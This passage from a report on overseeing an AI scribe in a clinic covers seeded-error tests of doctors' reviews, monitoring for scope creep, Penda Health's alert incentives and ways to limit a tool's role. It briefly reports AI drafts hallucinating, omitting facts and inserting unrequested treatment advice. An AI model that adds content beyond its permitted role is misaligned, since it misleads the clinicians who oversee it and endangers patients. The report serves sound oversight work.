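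For the test to be fair, doctors must see the consultation, because otherwise they can't notice what a draft leaves out. The clinic should therefore film role-played consultations of about four minutes, with a colleague playing an invented patient. Each doctor watches a consultation and then reviews the draft. If each doctor reviews 20 drafts, of which five contain one serious error each, the twelve doctors will face 60 seeded errors in all. At seven minutes per draft, including the film, this takes each doctor two hours and 20 minutes, which the clinic can spread over several weeks.

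The test errors should resemble those the scribe makes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a pilot in which doctors assessed 356 AI-drafted notes for four types of error and rated each error's potential for harm from 0 to 5. The clinic could use the same types and include only errors that two doctors independently rate as serious.

| Type of error | Example for the test | Number |
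|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient says penicillin once made her throat swell, and the draft leaves it out | 30 |
| Hallucination | The doctor stops a drug, and the draft says to continue it | 15 |
| Accidental inclusion | The patient's husband mentions his own chest pain, and the draft lists it among her symptoms | 10 |
| Bias | The patient can't afford her tablets, and the draft says she refuses treatment | 5 |

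Half of the errors are omissions because omissions were the most common kind of error in the simulated test that Kuhn cited, and the hardest to spot. The other 15 drafts that each doctor reviews should be correct, because otherwise a doctor who rewrote every draft would get a perfect score.

To keep the test blind, the managers should tell the doctors that they are testing the review and why, but not how many drafts contain errors or which ones. Each doctor should see the drafts in a different order, and whoever scores the reviews shouldn't know which doctor did each one. The managers should also promise to use the results only to assess the group. If doctors expect a reprimand, they will read the test drafts more carefully than they read drafts for real patients.

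Doctors will probably take some extra care because they know they are being tested, and a doctor who has found two errors in her first ten drafts will look hard for a third. Seeding errors at the realistic rate of 1 in 200 would avoid the second problem, but the clinic would need 12,000 drafts to include 60 errors. The test result is therefore close to a best case. The clinic can compare how long doctors spend on test drafts and real ones. If they spend two minutes on a test draft and five seconds on a real one, the result doesn't apply to their everyday reviews.

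The clinic should run the test on a separate training copy of the software with no connection to live records, prescriptions or referrals. It shouldn't put seeded errors into real drafts, because any that a doctor missed would end up in a real patient's record. The test patients should be invented, with obviously fictional names and identification numbers that can't belong to anyone. One person should keep the list of seeded errors, account for every faulty draft at the end and then delete them all.

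### Reading the result

Suppose the doctors catch all 60 errors. If their true miss rate were 5%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The managers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true miss rate for similar errors under test conditions is below about 5%, but not that it is zero. If the doctors miss some, this upper limit rises quickly.

| Errors missed out of 60 | Miss rate in the test | True miss rate, with 95% confidence |
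|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Below about 5% |
| 3 | 5% | Below about 12% |
| 6 | 10% | Below about 19% |
| 30 | 50% | Below about 61% |

These limits treat the 60 errors as independent. If two doctors account for most of the misses, the group result is less certain than the table shows. The clinic also can't use the test to rank its doctors, because each of them faced only five errors. A doctor who caught all five might still miss up to 45% of such errors in the long run.

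The managers should look at which kinds of errors got through as well as how many. If doctors caught only 15 of the 30 omissions but all 30 of the other errors, the overall miss rate of 25% would not show that they were missing half of the most common kind of error.

They should also agree on a pass mark beforehand, or they may do what NASA did and accept whatever result they get. It helps to work out how often a given miss rate would let a serious error into a patient's record. The clinic produces 240 notes a day, so if 1 in 200 contains a serious error, doctors have an average of 1.2 to catch each day. If they miss 10% of these errors, one gets through about every eight working days, and if they miss half, three get through each week.

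Like a single-session experiment, a single test can't show habituation. The clinic has to repeat it on the same doctors, perhaps every six months, with new errors of similar difficulty. A drop from 54 errors caught to 51 could easily be chance, but a drop to 42 would be hard to explain that way. Ideally the clinic would have run the first test in January, soon after the doctors' training, and it should test that early with the next tool it buys.

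Review times can help explain a poor result. If the doctors who missed errors were the ones who hurried, they may need more time or a reason to use the time they have. If they read slowly and still missed the omissions, telling them to read more carefully won't help, and the clinic will have to change how it asks them to review.

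## Monitoring everyday use for signs of a wider role

A seeded-error test takes each of the clinic's doctors more than two hours, so the managers can run one only occasionally. The test also covers only consultation notes, so it wouldn't show whether the scribe had started writing letters. To find out what the scribe does between tests, the managers have to look at how staff use it on ordinary days.

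### Why accuracy checks miss a wider role

Suppose someone at the clinic compares 50 notes with their recordings every month and counts the errors. Between January and December, the scribe also starts producing letters, codes and follow-up suggestions, but the error count stays level because the check covers only notes.

Checking every kind of output could be even more misleading if the clinic reports a single error rate. Suppose 4% of notes and 1% of suggested codes contain an error. If codes grow from none to half of all outputs, the combined rate falls from 4% to 2.5%. Managers would see an improvement, even though the notes are no better and nobody approved using the scribe to suggest codes.

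An accuracy check also stops at the output, so it can't detect a change in how people review or use a draft.

### What organisations monitor, and what they find hard

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4), which draws on three workshops and 87 papers. The report sorts monitoring into six kinds by what it checks: whether a system still works as intended, provides a consistent service, serves its users well, resists attack, follows the rules, or has good effects on society.

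Scope creep belongs mostly under the third kind, which Rao and colleagues call human factors monitoring, and partly under the fifth, which includes compliance with an organisation's own rules. Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers, and the report lists more unsolved problems for it than for the other kinds. They suggest that researchers have relatively neglected it.

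The clinic would recognise several of those problems. Usage records often don't show what a person wanted from a request. Organisations may not know who is using a system, and one participant pointed out that the stakes change if the users are children or doctors. Participants also thought that organisations learned too little from the usage data they already collect. One asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behaviour as they use a system. Another asked what a system is actually used for and how that shifts from what people expected before its release, which is very close to asking how to detect scope creep.

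The report collects what practitioners said and wrote, so we can't use it to estimate how many organisations have these problems, and it contains no tested method for solving them. The signals below are a reasonable starting point for a clinic, but nobody has shown how reliably they indicate a wider role.

### Six signals

| Signal | Where to find it | What may have widened | An innocent explanation |
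|---|---|---|---|
| New types of request | The scribe's log of templates and typed instructions | The task | A doctor tried the letter button once and deleted the result |
| Patients outside the assessed group | The scribe's log matched with ages and interpreter bookings | The group of patients | A mother discussed her own health in an appointment booked for her child |
| New user roles | The list of accounts, with job titles | The users | A receptionist has an account only to reset passwords |
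| Less time from draft to sign-off | The times at which a doctor opened and signed each draft | Human review | The consultations were simpler and the notes shorter |
| More drafts accepted unedited | A comparison of drafts with signed notes | Human review | The drafts improved |
| Outputs reused in later decisions | Referrals, recall lists and reports that contain the scribe's text | The weight in the decision | A colleague read a signed note, which is what notes are for |

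The managers need figures from January for comparison, and they should check the first three signals against the permitted role. A computer can count these signals for every use if the log records them.

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has produced counts of this kind. In 2024 its staff could press a button to get advice on a patient from AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analysed eight months of logs and found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits. Penda wanted that growth, so the rise alone was not a sign of scope creep.

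Staff chose between several ready-made requests, and the share of AI-assisted visits in which they asked only for a management plan rose from 2.5% in February to 33% in March, then fell to about 15% by September. A manager who had approved the tool mainly for checking diagnoses would have wanted to know about the March increase. General consultations accounted for 97.6% of requests. The other 2.4% amounted to about 1,800 requests, including 565 from routine baby checks. An organisation that had assessed such a tool only for general consultations should look at the number of requests from other visits as well as the percentage.

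The log fields that Obong'o and colleagues list don't include the job of the person using the tool. In an interview, a nurse told them that she and her colleagues mostly used it in antenatal care. Talking to staff can fill a gap like this much sooner than rebuilding the log.

Sign-off time, the gap between opening a draft and signing it, is easy to measure but can mislead. It is better for finding missing reviews than for confirming good ones. At 250 words a minute, a doctor needs 72 seconds to read a 300-word note. If she signs a draft five seconds after opening it, she hasn't read it all in that time, though she may have read it earlier on another screen while the patient was getting dressed. A long gap is even weaker evidence that she read it, because she may have opened the draft and gone to lunch.

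If doctors start editing fewer drafts, the managers need to know whether the drafts improved. Suppose doctors edited 60% of drafts in January and 20% in October. Someone could check 100 original drafts from each month against the recordings. If 60 of the January drafts needed correcting and only 20 of the October ones did, better software explains the change. If 60 needed correcting in both months, the doctors are leaving more errors uncorrected. The clinic can make this comparison only if it kept some January recordings, with the patients' agreement, so it has to plan in advance.

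Reuse is the hardest signal to find, because the later decision may happen in another department months afterwards. For example, a manager might use the scribe's suggested codes to list patients to call in for diabetes checks, and nobody would see this in the scribe's own log. Weightmans' *When AI Comes To The Coroner’s Court* (2026), a law firm's advice to healthcare providers, warns that after a death providers may have to establish which product and version was in use and how it influenced later decisions. Labelling AI-drafted text in the record, and keeping the label when someone copies the text, would help with both inquests and routine monitoring.

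Participants in NIST's workshops also mentioned two ways measurement goes wrong. The streetlight effect is the tendency to look where data is plentiful, which at the clinic would mean studying sign-off times and ignoring reuse. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people are under pressure to meet it. If the managers announce that they will question anyone who signs within 30 seconds, some doctors will keep the draft open just past the limit without reading it more carefully.

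### Checking a random sample of 60 uses

Some departures from the permitted role are visible only to a person who reads the record. A log doesn't reliably show whether a line about a blood test came from the doctor or from the scribe. The clinic produces 240 drafts a day, or 5,040 in a month of 21 working days, which is too many to read. Instead, a computer could choose 60 of the month's uses at random, and Dr Hallam, who owns the permitted role, could compare each with the written page. At three minutes each, this would take three hours.

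If 5% of uses fall outside the permitted role, the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same calculation as for the 60 seeded errors.

| Share of uses outside the role | Such uses in a month | Chance that the sample includes at least one | Chance that it includes three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 45% | 2% |
| 2% | 101 | 70% | 12% |
| 5% | 252 | 95% | 58% |
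| 10% | 504 | More than 99% | 95% |

These figures assume that Dr Hallam recognises any out-of-role use she sees. Even then, finding none in the sample can't rule out a share just under 5%, or about 250 uses in the month. If she finds one, her best estimate of the share is 1.7%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 9%. She also can't conclude much from finding one in March and three in April, because chance alone often produces a difference that size.

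The sample will usually miss rare uses. If a nurse used the scribe twice in the month, the sample has only about a 2% chance of including either occasion. The clinic would find her immediately by counting user accounts, so it should keep the sample for questions that a full count can't answer.

The sample also comes from the scribe's log, which leaves out shadow use. NIST's participants described staff who have an approved tool at work but still send some queries to an AI service through a personal account. A note may also appear to fit the permitted role even though the doctor signed it without reading it.

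As with the pass mark for the seeded-error test, the managers should decide in advance what result will make them act. One of NIST's participants complained that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring found an anomaly. It is tempting to wait for three cases out of 60, so as not to overreact to a single mistake, but the table shows that this rule would miss a 5% problem about four times in ten. A sensible rule for the clinic has two levels:

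- **One use outside the role.** Within a week, Dr Hallam asks the person what happened and searches the whole month's log for others like it.
- **Three or more, or a single serious one.** She takes the matter to the managers at once. Serious cases include a treatment suggestion that nobody made aloud, a child's consultation and a note that went into the record unsigned.

The first level takes little effort because it commits the clinic only to finding out more. Most single cases may be accidents. But if the search finds 80 letters, the managers will know that the one in the sample was part of a pattern.

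### Penda Health's "left in red" rate

Penda redesigned AI Consult in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for its advice. It now checks the record in the background whenever a clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, and a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge the red alert but can then continue without changing anything.

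*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda monitored this version. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response on at least one part of the record was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the tool checks again and usually turns yellow or green, so in a visit left in red, an alert apparently had no effect.

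Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. This let Penda measure how often visits would end with a red alert if clinicians didn't see the alerts.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference, even though Penda reviewed them and thought most were good. The measure couldn't show whether clinicians hadn't seen the alerts, had seen them but not read them, or had read them and disagreed. Penda sent people to sit with clinicians at every clinic. They found that the software had become so slow that advice often arrived too late, and that some clinicians wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines. Penda made the software faster, coached staff to write notes during the visit,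 and told clinicians how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group.

The study covered almost 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated a sample of the records without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and their ratings agreed only moderately. After the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Their visits were also longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The share of patients who reported still feeling unwell didn't differ significantly between the groups (3.8% and 4.3%). OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

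A later randomised trial of a nearly identical version had a less encouraging main result. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (June 2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed more than 9,000 patients at Penda's clinics for two weeks. Treatment failed in 2.2% of those whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was also consistent with no benefit (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.55 to 1.08). The tool did improve clinicians' records, including their diagnoses and treatment plans.

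### Whether rewarding staff gives the system more authority

This report is mostly concerned with staff paying AI tools too much attention, but Penda worried that its staff paid theirs too little. It therefore calculated how often each clinician left an alert unresolved, showed them which tenth of their peers they fell into, and praised those who did well. A similar practice went badly wrong at NaviHealth, which measured how far its staff departed from an algorithm. In both cases, a person who disagreed with the software got a worse score, even if she was right.

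The rewards gave AI Consult more authority, as Penda intended, and there were strong reasons for this. Safety alerts don't protect patients if clinicians ignore them, and in the first month the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors. That month, an infant with low oxygen died after a visit in which the tool had repeatedly recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw those alerts, which the software did not yet display reliably. Penda's leaders had also openly approved this role for the tool, after checking 100 cases from the earlier version for safety. And clinicians seemed to learn from the tool, since the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%.

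The trial's experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed the advice in full only 20% of the time. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. The trial had added no incentives, and these figures suggest that incentives might have benefited patients.

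However, the experts also judged 4% of the alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. A clinician whose ranking depends on clearing red alerts has a reason to follow those too. Korom and colleagues found treatment errors in 68% of Penda visits where the treatment was left in red, compared with 34% where it ended in green, so those alerts were often justified. But in the remaining third of the red visits, the raters found no serious treatment error, and some of those clinicians were probably right to proceed despite the alert. For tests and scans, the error rate was about 30% whether the tool ended in red or green, though there were few red cases. Pushing staff to obey those alerts would have increased the tool's authority with no sign of better care.

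Clinicians can also clear an alert by changing their notes without changing the care they give. If the tool flags a history as lacking detail, a hurried clinician might add a sentence about a question she never asked. The alert rate would then fall, and care would appear to have improved.

A fairer reward would depend on whether the clinician was right. Penda could ask a senior doctor to review a random sample of red alerts each month, including some that staff obeyed, and count a justified refusal as a success. This takes more work than reading the "left in red" rate from a database, but it would also warn managers if staff began to follow bad advice. The rate alone can't show this, because it could be zero whether clinicians are excellent or just obedient.

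### Why incident reports are not enough

An organisation that relies on staff to report problems may receive few reports. In Britain, people can report problems with medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. HSJ (2026), a trade journal for health service managers, found that the scheme had received only five reports about ambient scribes in the 12 months to the beginning of May 2026. They concerned incorrect information, errors in saving files, and patients' consent.

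Five reports is very few for a technology that GPs already use widely. If 1 draft in 200 contains a serious error, the imaginary clinic alone would produce five such drafts in just over four working days. Doctors should catch most of those before they reach the record, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but experts told HSJ that they had also expected more reports. Scribe use is also growing quickly. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* mentions a single purchase covering all 1,239 GP practices in the Midlands and 15 NHS trusts.

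Part of the reason is that many providers don't know about the scheme or are too busy to use it. HSJ searched the reporting website for the 23 suppliers on NHS England's register and found only three. Anyone complaining about the others had to find a separate form. The MHRA added the missing 20 after HSJ asked about them. Staff may be even less sure that they should use a device-reporting scheme since the MHRA's July guidance that administrative scribes aren't medical devices.

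Better forms would not fully solve the problem, because people report only what they notice and regard as wrong. Penda has had an internal reporting system since 2020, and over the ten weeks of its study, staff filed 12 patient safety reports. Judging by the study's figures, the independent physicians found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated. Many of those errors will have done no harm, but the comparison shows how much a good reporting system can miss. Staff are even less likely to report scope creep, because when the clinic's scribe writes a good letter, the doctor has no incident to describe.

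The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, opened an investigation into hospital scribes in August 2026. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* gives three main reasons: adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications, national work has focused more on efficiency than risk, and the routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new dangers. The investigators will examine how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who is accountable for their safety locally and nationally.

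HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027 and has listed no interim findings. Its investigation focuses on acute hospital care for adults, so its report may include little about GP practices or children. A clinic that wants to know sooner whether its scribe's role has widened can ask its staff, for example by setting aside five minutes of a monthly meeting to discuss any uses of the scribe that aren't on the permitted-role page.

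## Keeping the role within its limits

When the clinic's managers discover that doctors are using the scribe for letters, the easiest response, an email reminding everyone that it is only for consultation notes, will probably achieve very little because a doctor who is running late can ignore it. The MHRA tells manufacturers to use warnings only after trying design and other protective measures, including against misuse they could reasonably foresee. The same order makes sense for a deployer, and here it would mean removing the option to write letters before relying on a reminder.

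The managers should therefore look first at the product, then at the doctors' timetable, then at how doctors review drafts, and last at rules and training. They will probably need to make changes in all four areas, because no product setting can make a doctor read a draft.

### Limits built into the product

The clinic does not allow the scribe to be used for letters, clinical codes, suggested treatments or free-text instructions. Dr Hallam can ask the supplier to turn off these functions for the whole clinic. She can also restrict accounts to doctors who have completed the training. If the scribe connects to the appointment system, the supplier may be able to block its use in children's appointments.

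New features also need a default setting. The June update added suggested codes that were already switched on, so they would become part of the scribe's role unless somebody objected. If the contract requires new features to arrive switched off, the role stays the same until somebody asks for a change.

These limits work against both causes of scope creep. A doctor under pressure can't take a shortcut that the software doesn't offer, and a disabled function stays disabled however relaxed people become. But the limits don't stop a doctor from signing approved notes unread, or a social worker from following a score she doubts.

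A language model can also put unapproved content inside an approved document. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account of using a scribe in a cardiology clinic, describes a draft containing the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient talked about their cancer history. No setting turns off lines like that. The supplier could add a filter that deletes any advice it can't match to the transcript, but it would sometimes delete genuine advice that the scribe had reworded, and the doctor would have to notice the omission.

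Delegates at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop, whose suggestions are not MHRA policy, thought disclaimers alone were insufficient. They wanted manufacturers to add technical guardrails, such as restricting a product's responses to predefined uses, disabling diagnostic outputs in non-clinical tools, and prompting people to seek professional advice when they enter something high-risk. They also advised against names like "Clinical Companion" for tools with no clinical purpose.

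They also proposed a "Disqualification Statement", in which a manufacturer would explain why its product is not a medical device and how it guards against function creep. The MHRA wouldn't enforce these statements, but a hospital could ask for one before buying and write the manufacturer's promises into the contract.

The workshop produced opinions but no test results. This hardly matters for simple limits, since removing the letter button obviously stops doctors from using it. But we need evidence to know what doctors will use instead.

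### Whether strict limits drive people to chatbots

Numan, one of the companies at the workshop, runs an AI health coach called Nu, which it presents as a wellness tool. Numan planned to have Nu explain users' blood test results, but delegates thought that using personal medical data in this way might make Nu a medical device. Leaving the feature out would keep Nu within its role, but the patient might be no safer, because they can paste the results into a general-purpose chatbot that may have no such restriction.

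Staff can do the same. A doctor whose scribe no longer has a letter button could paste her signed note into a chatbot on her phone and ask for a letter. The clinic would then have no log of the letter, which the scribe would at least have recorded, and no control over where the patient's data went.

Shadow use does happen, as Bruff and participants in NIST's workshops reported, but their anecdotes don't show how common it is or whether strict limits cause it. In Bruff's example, staff had no approved tool at all, which is a reason to give people access to one. Some of the pressure to use AI tools also comes from competition. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how people oversee AI agents, one participant said that without AI tools "we will be behind", because others were using them.

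The delegates proposed that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice. A clinic can't make that happen, and the change would also take information away from people who have nowhere else to ask.

The clinic can do more about its own staff. It can answer requests quickly, because a doctor who expects a decision on letters within two weeks has less reason to find a workaround than one who expects to wait until next year. It can be strictest about functions that could do serious harm, such as suggested treatments, and first assess those that many people want and a doctor can easily check. It can also monitor whether staff turn to outside chatbots. If visits to chatbot sites from the clinic's computers double in the month after the letter button disappears, managers will know that the limit has a downside, although they won't see what happens on personal phones.

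The objection is a good reason to have few limits and explain them, but not to have none. If the clinic let the scribe do whatever a chatbot can do, doctors would have less reason to go elsewhere, but the clinic would have assessed almost none of the tasks they used it for.

### Protecting the time for review

Limiting workload addresses efficiency pressure directly. Managers schedule review time as they would an appointment, and they don't use any time saved to book more patients until a test with deliberately planted errors shows that doctors still catch errors at the new pace.

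The evidence that time matters is indirect. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* said that under time pressure they prioritized finishing the task over understanding how the AI had produced its output. One said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Doctors who don't notice that they are working this way can't be relied on to tell their managers that they need more time.

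Experiments give a more mixed picture of extra time, which seems to let people reconsider but doesn't always lead them to a better answer. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support in medical emergencies, describes earlier work in which people with more time were more likely to move far enough away from an AI's wrong predictions. It also describes an experiment in which extra time made people more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's. The participants weren't experts in the tasks, which included estimating counts and predicting students' performance.

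*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and rewarding good oversight. At the clinic, that would mean dropping any target for appointments per doctor that leaves too little time for review. This proposal is untested, though NaviHealth's length-of-stay targets show how much harm a bad metric can do.

Protecting doctors' review time limits how many patients the clinic can see. With three-minute reviews, each doctor could take on up to three extra patients a day. If the managers hold patient numbers steady for six weeks while they test the review, the twelve doctors forgo up to 1,080 appointments, and some patients will wait longer. The managers should therefore arrange the test before the freeze begins, so that the freeze doesn't drag on. They should also check that doctors use the time for reviewing, since other work tends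 to fill free time in a busy clinic.

### Making a judgement before seeing the output

Protected time won't help much if habit is the problem. One way to interrupt a habit is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing because they force people to think when they might otherwise just accept the machine's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of AI explanation in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance, meaning that people accepted fewer wrong suggestions. They mostly helped people who enjoy mental effort, who may not be those who need help most.

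Cognitive forcing can also make people reject good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) cites a study in which people relied less on both the AI's correct and incorrect predictions. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that the designs that best reduced overreliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. If a clinic imposes such a design, doctors may comply grudgingly, typing "agree" into a box.

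Recent trials have had mixed results on whether judging first works. The clearest positive result is from outside medicine. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomised 240 trainee teachers in China to judge classroom scenarios before seeing an AI recommendation, after seeing it, or without AI. Half of the recommendations were deliberately misleading. When the advice was misleading, those who judged first had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). When it was good, the two AI groups didn't differ significantly, though the estimate slightly favoured seeing the advice first.

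The most discouraging result comes from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), in which 48 participants classified 40 heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. More than a third of the participants were final-year medical students, and the rest were doctors. The researchers told them that the AI was 96% accurate, then made it steadily worse, from 90% correct in the first ten recordings to 0% in the last ten. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's.

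In the last ten recordings, participants who judged first ended up with 52% correct answers, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The unaided answers of those who judged first had not become significantly worse, so they were abandoning correct answers for wrong ones. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had deteriorated, and when the researchers asked directly, only 18 said they had noticed. Real malfunctions are unlikely to be so sudden or complete, but an AI that is always wrong should be easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong.

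Other studies have found no benefit either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites one with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that the timing of the advice did not significantly affect how often people followed wrong advice, though there may have been too few such cases to detect an effect.

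Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), had 70 US doctors work through written cases, with either the AI or the doctor giving an opinion first. Doctors scored 75% using conventional resources, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they did. The difference between the two orders wasn't significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. But the AI did well by itself, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors would resist bad advice.

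Judging first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case in that trial, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. When the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. They also found that the AI often repeated the diagnoses of doctors who went first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. An organisation that asks staff to judge first should therefore hide their answers from the AI, because its agreement is otherwise little evidence that they're right.

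The results may conflict because judging first helps only if people have good reason to trust their own answer. The participants listening to heart sounds lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. A doctor reviewing a scribe's draft is in a stronger position because she was in the room. This is a guess, since none of these trials involved scribes.

The clinic could try a small version in which the doctor, before a draft opens, types what she decided, any change to the patient's medicines and any allergy the patient mentioned. She can then compare the draft with her notes, which should help most with omissions. If this takes 20 seconds for each of her 23 patients, it adds nearly eight minutes to her day. With three-minute reviews she would have only six minutes to spare, so the managers would have to give up one of the extra appointments.

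The case is better for a home-care score. A social worker could record how many visits she thinks a client needs before seeing the score, and the council would have a running record of how often social workers change their estimates after seeing it. Patients may prefer this order too. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, which used invented consultations, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the doctor made an independent assessment first.

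In an emergency, the AI's advice should come first. A stroke team, for example, shouldn't have to fill in a box before it sees an alert. One experiment described in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* suggested that this order gives a better balance of accuracy and speed under time pressure.

### Varying how closely people review

Doctors can't give twenty drafts in a row the same attention, so the clinic could tell them which ones need the most. Drafts from consultations with several people in the room or a complicated history would get a longer review, as would a few chosen at random. Spending five minutes on each of six drafts and two minutes on each of the other fourteen takes 58 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for spending three on each. Two minutes is still long enough to read a full page. The random choices are meant to stop doctors from assuming that an ordinary-looking draft is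 safe.

Two experiments suggest that well-timed prompts can help. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), the researchers made people wait ten seconds before deciding only when their trust in the AI was above 8 out of 10. The pause reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate. A clinic can't keep asking doctors for a trust score, but it could trigger a pause after a doctor signs, say, ten drafts in a row without editing them.

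*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 doctors on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The preprint's result is promising, but the clinic would have to pay for three more models, and doctors might trust a green light without checking the recommendation themselves.

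*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) gives that worry some support. It tested an AI that withheld some of its predictions about what was causing patients' respiratory failure, leaving clinicians to judge those causes themselves. This reduced the overall harm from automation bias, but clinicians missed more conditions that were present, even though they had all confirmed in a knowledge check that the AI was giving no opinion on the conditions it left out. If the clinic marks some drafts as needing extra care, its doctors may likewise be reassured when a draft has no mark.

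Making the check easier may be as useful as making it compulsory. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than working it out alone. An AI scribe that linked each line of a draft to the matching moment in the recording would make invented lines quicker to spot, but it wouldn't reveal what the draft left out.

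### Practising without the tool

Regular practice protects the skills people need for review, which the Polish colonoscopy study suggests they may lose. It also helps the organisation cope when the tool breaks down, so staff find it easier to reject a bad output.

No trial discussed here tests whether a monthly session without AI preserves skill, or how often people would need one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest, without having measured it, that making an independent assessment each time might help but would slow diagnosis.

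The clinic can calculate the time that practice takes more easily than the benefit. A doctor with 20 patients who writes all her notes herself one day a month spends 120 minutes on them instead of 60, which fits into her day. With 23 patients, she would need 138 minutes and have only 75, so the managers would have to book fewer patients on practice days. Writing two or three notes a week from scratch would take less time, and comparing them with the scribe's drafts afterwards would also show her what the scribe tends to leave out.

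### Owners, expiry dates, bans and training

Organisational measures depend most on people remembering and caring about them, but they cover changes that no setting can prevent. The owner named on the permitted-role page should be responsible for noticing when the role widens, as well as for taking requests for new uses. In HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026), interim chief executive Rosie Benneyworth supports clear lines of accountability but adds that no organisation can manage AI's safety alone. Dr Hallam therefore needs a named contact at the supplier who will tell her about updates before they arrive.

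Dr Hallam also needs some independence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends that the person overseeing an AI system should not benefit when its output gets approved. If the managers judged her on how many hours the scribe saved, she would have a reason not to examine closely how doctors were saving them.

Expiring permissions counteract habit. People can easily overlook a review date, but if the clinic's permission to use the scribe expires on 1 July, the scribe stops unless the managers renew it. At each renewal, the managers should compare current use with the original January page. If they compare it with whatever they accepted last time, they repeat the mistake NASA's engineers made with the O-rings. Renewal may itself become automatic, so the managers should have to see the latest seeded-error result and usage sample before they sign. They also need a month's notice, or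 the scribe could stop working during a Monday clinic.

A ban on using a tool in statutory decisions is simple to explain and addresses the risk that a draft or score will settle a question about someone's legal rights. Some councils already keep transcription tools out of statutory assessments. But statutory work also has the heaviest paperwork, and Dumfries and Galloway chose adult protection for its pilot partly because the work was governed by statute. The tool can also influence a decision despite a ban, for example when a social worker writes the assessment herself but relies on six months of case notes that the tool drafted.

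A softer limit leaves the choice to the professional. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) covers a public dialogue with 41 people, commissioned by the healthcare AI firm Newton's Tree. Participants wanted patients to be able to opt out, and clinicians to have discretion about using a scribe in sensitive consultations, such as those about domestic abuse. Discretion is more flexible than a ban, but it relies on busy clinicians choosing the slower option.

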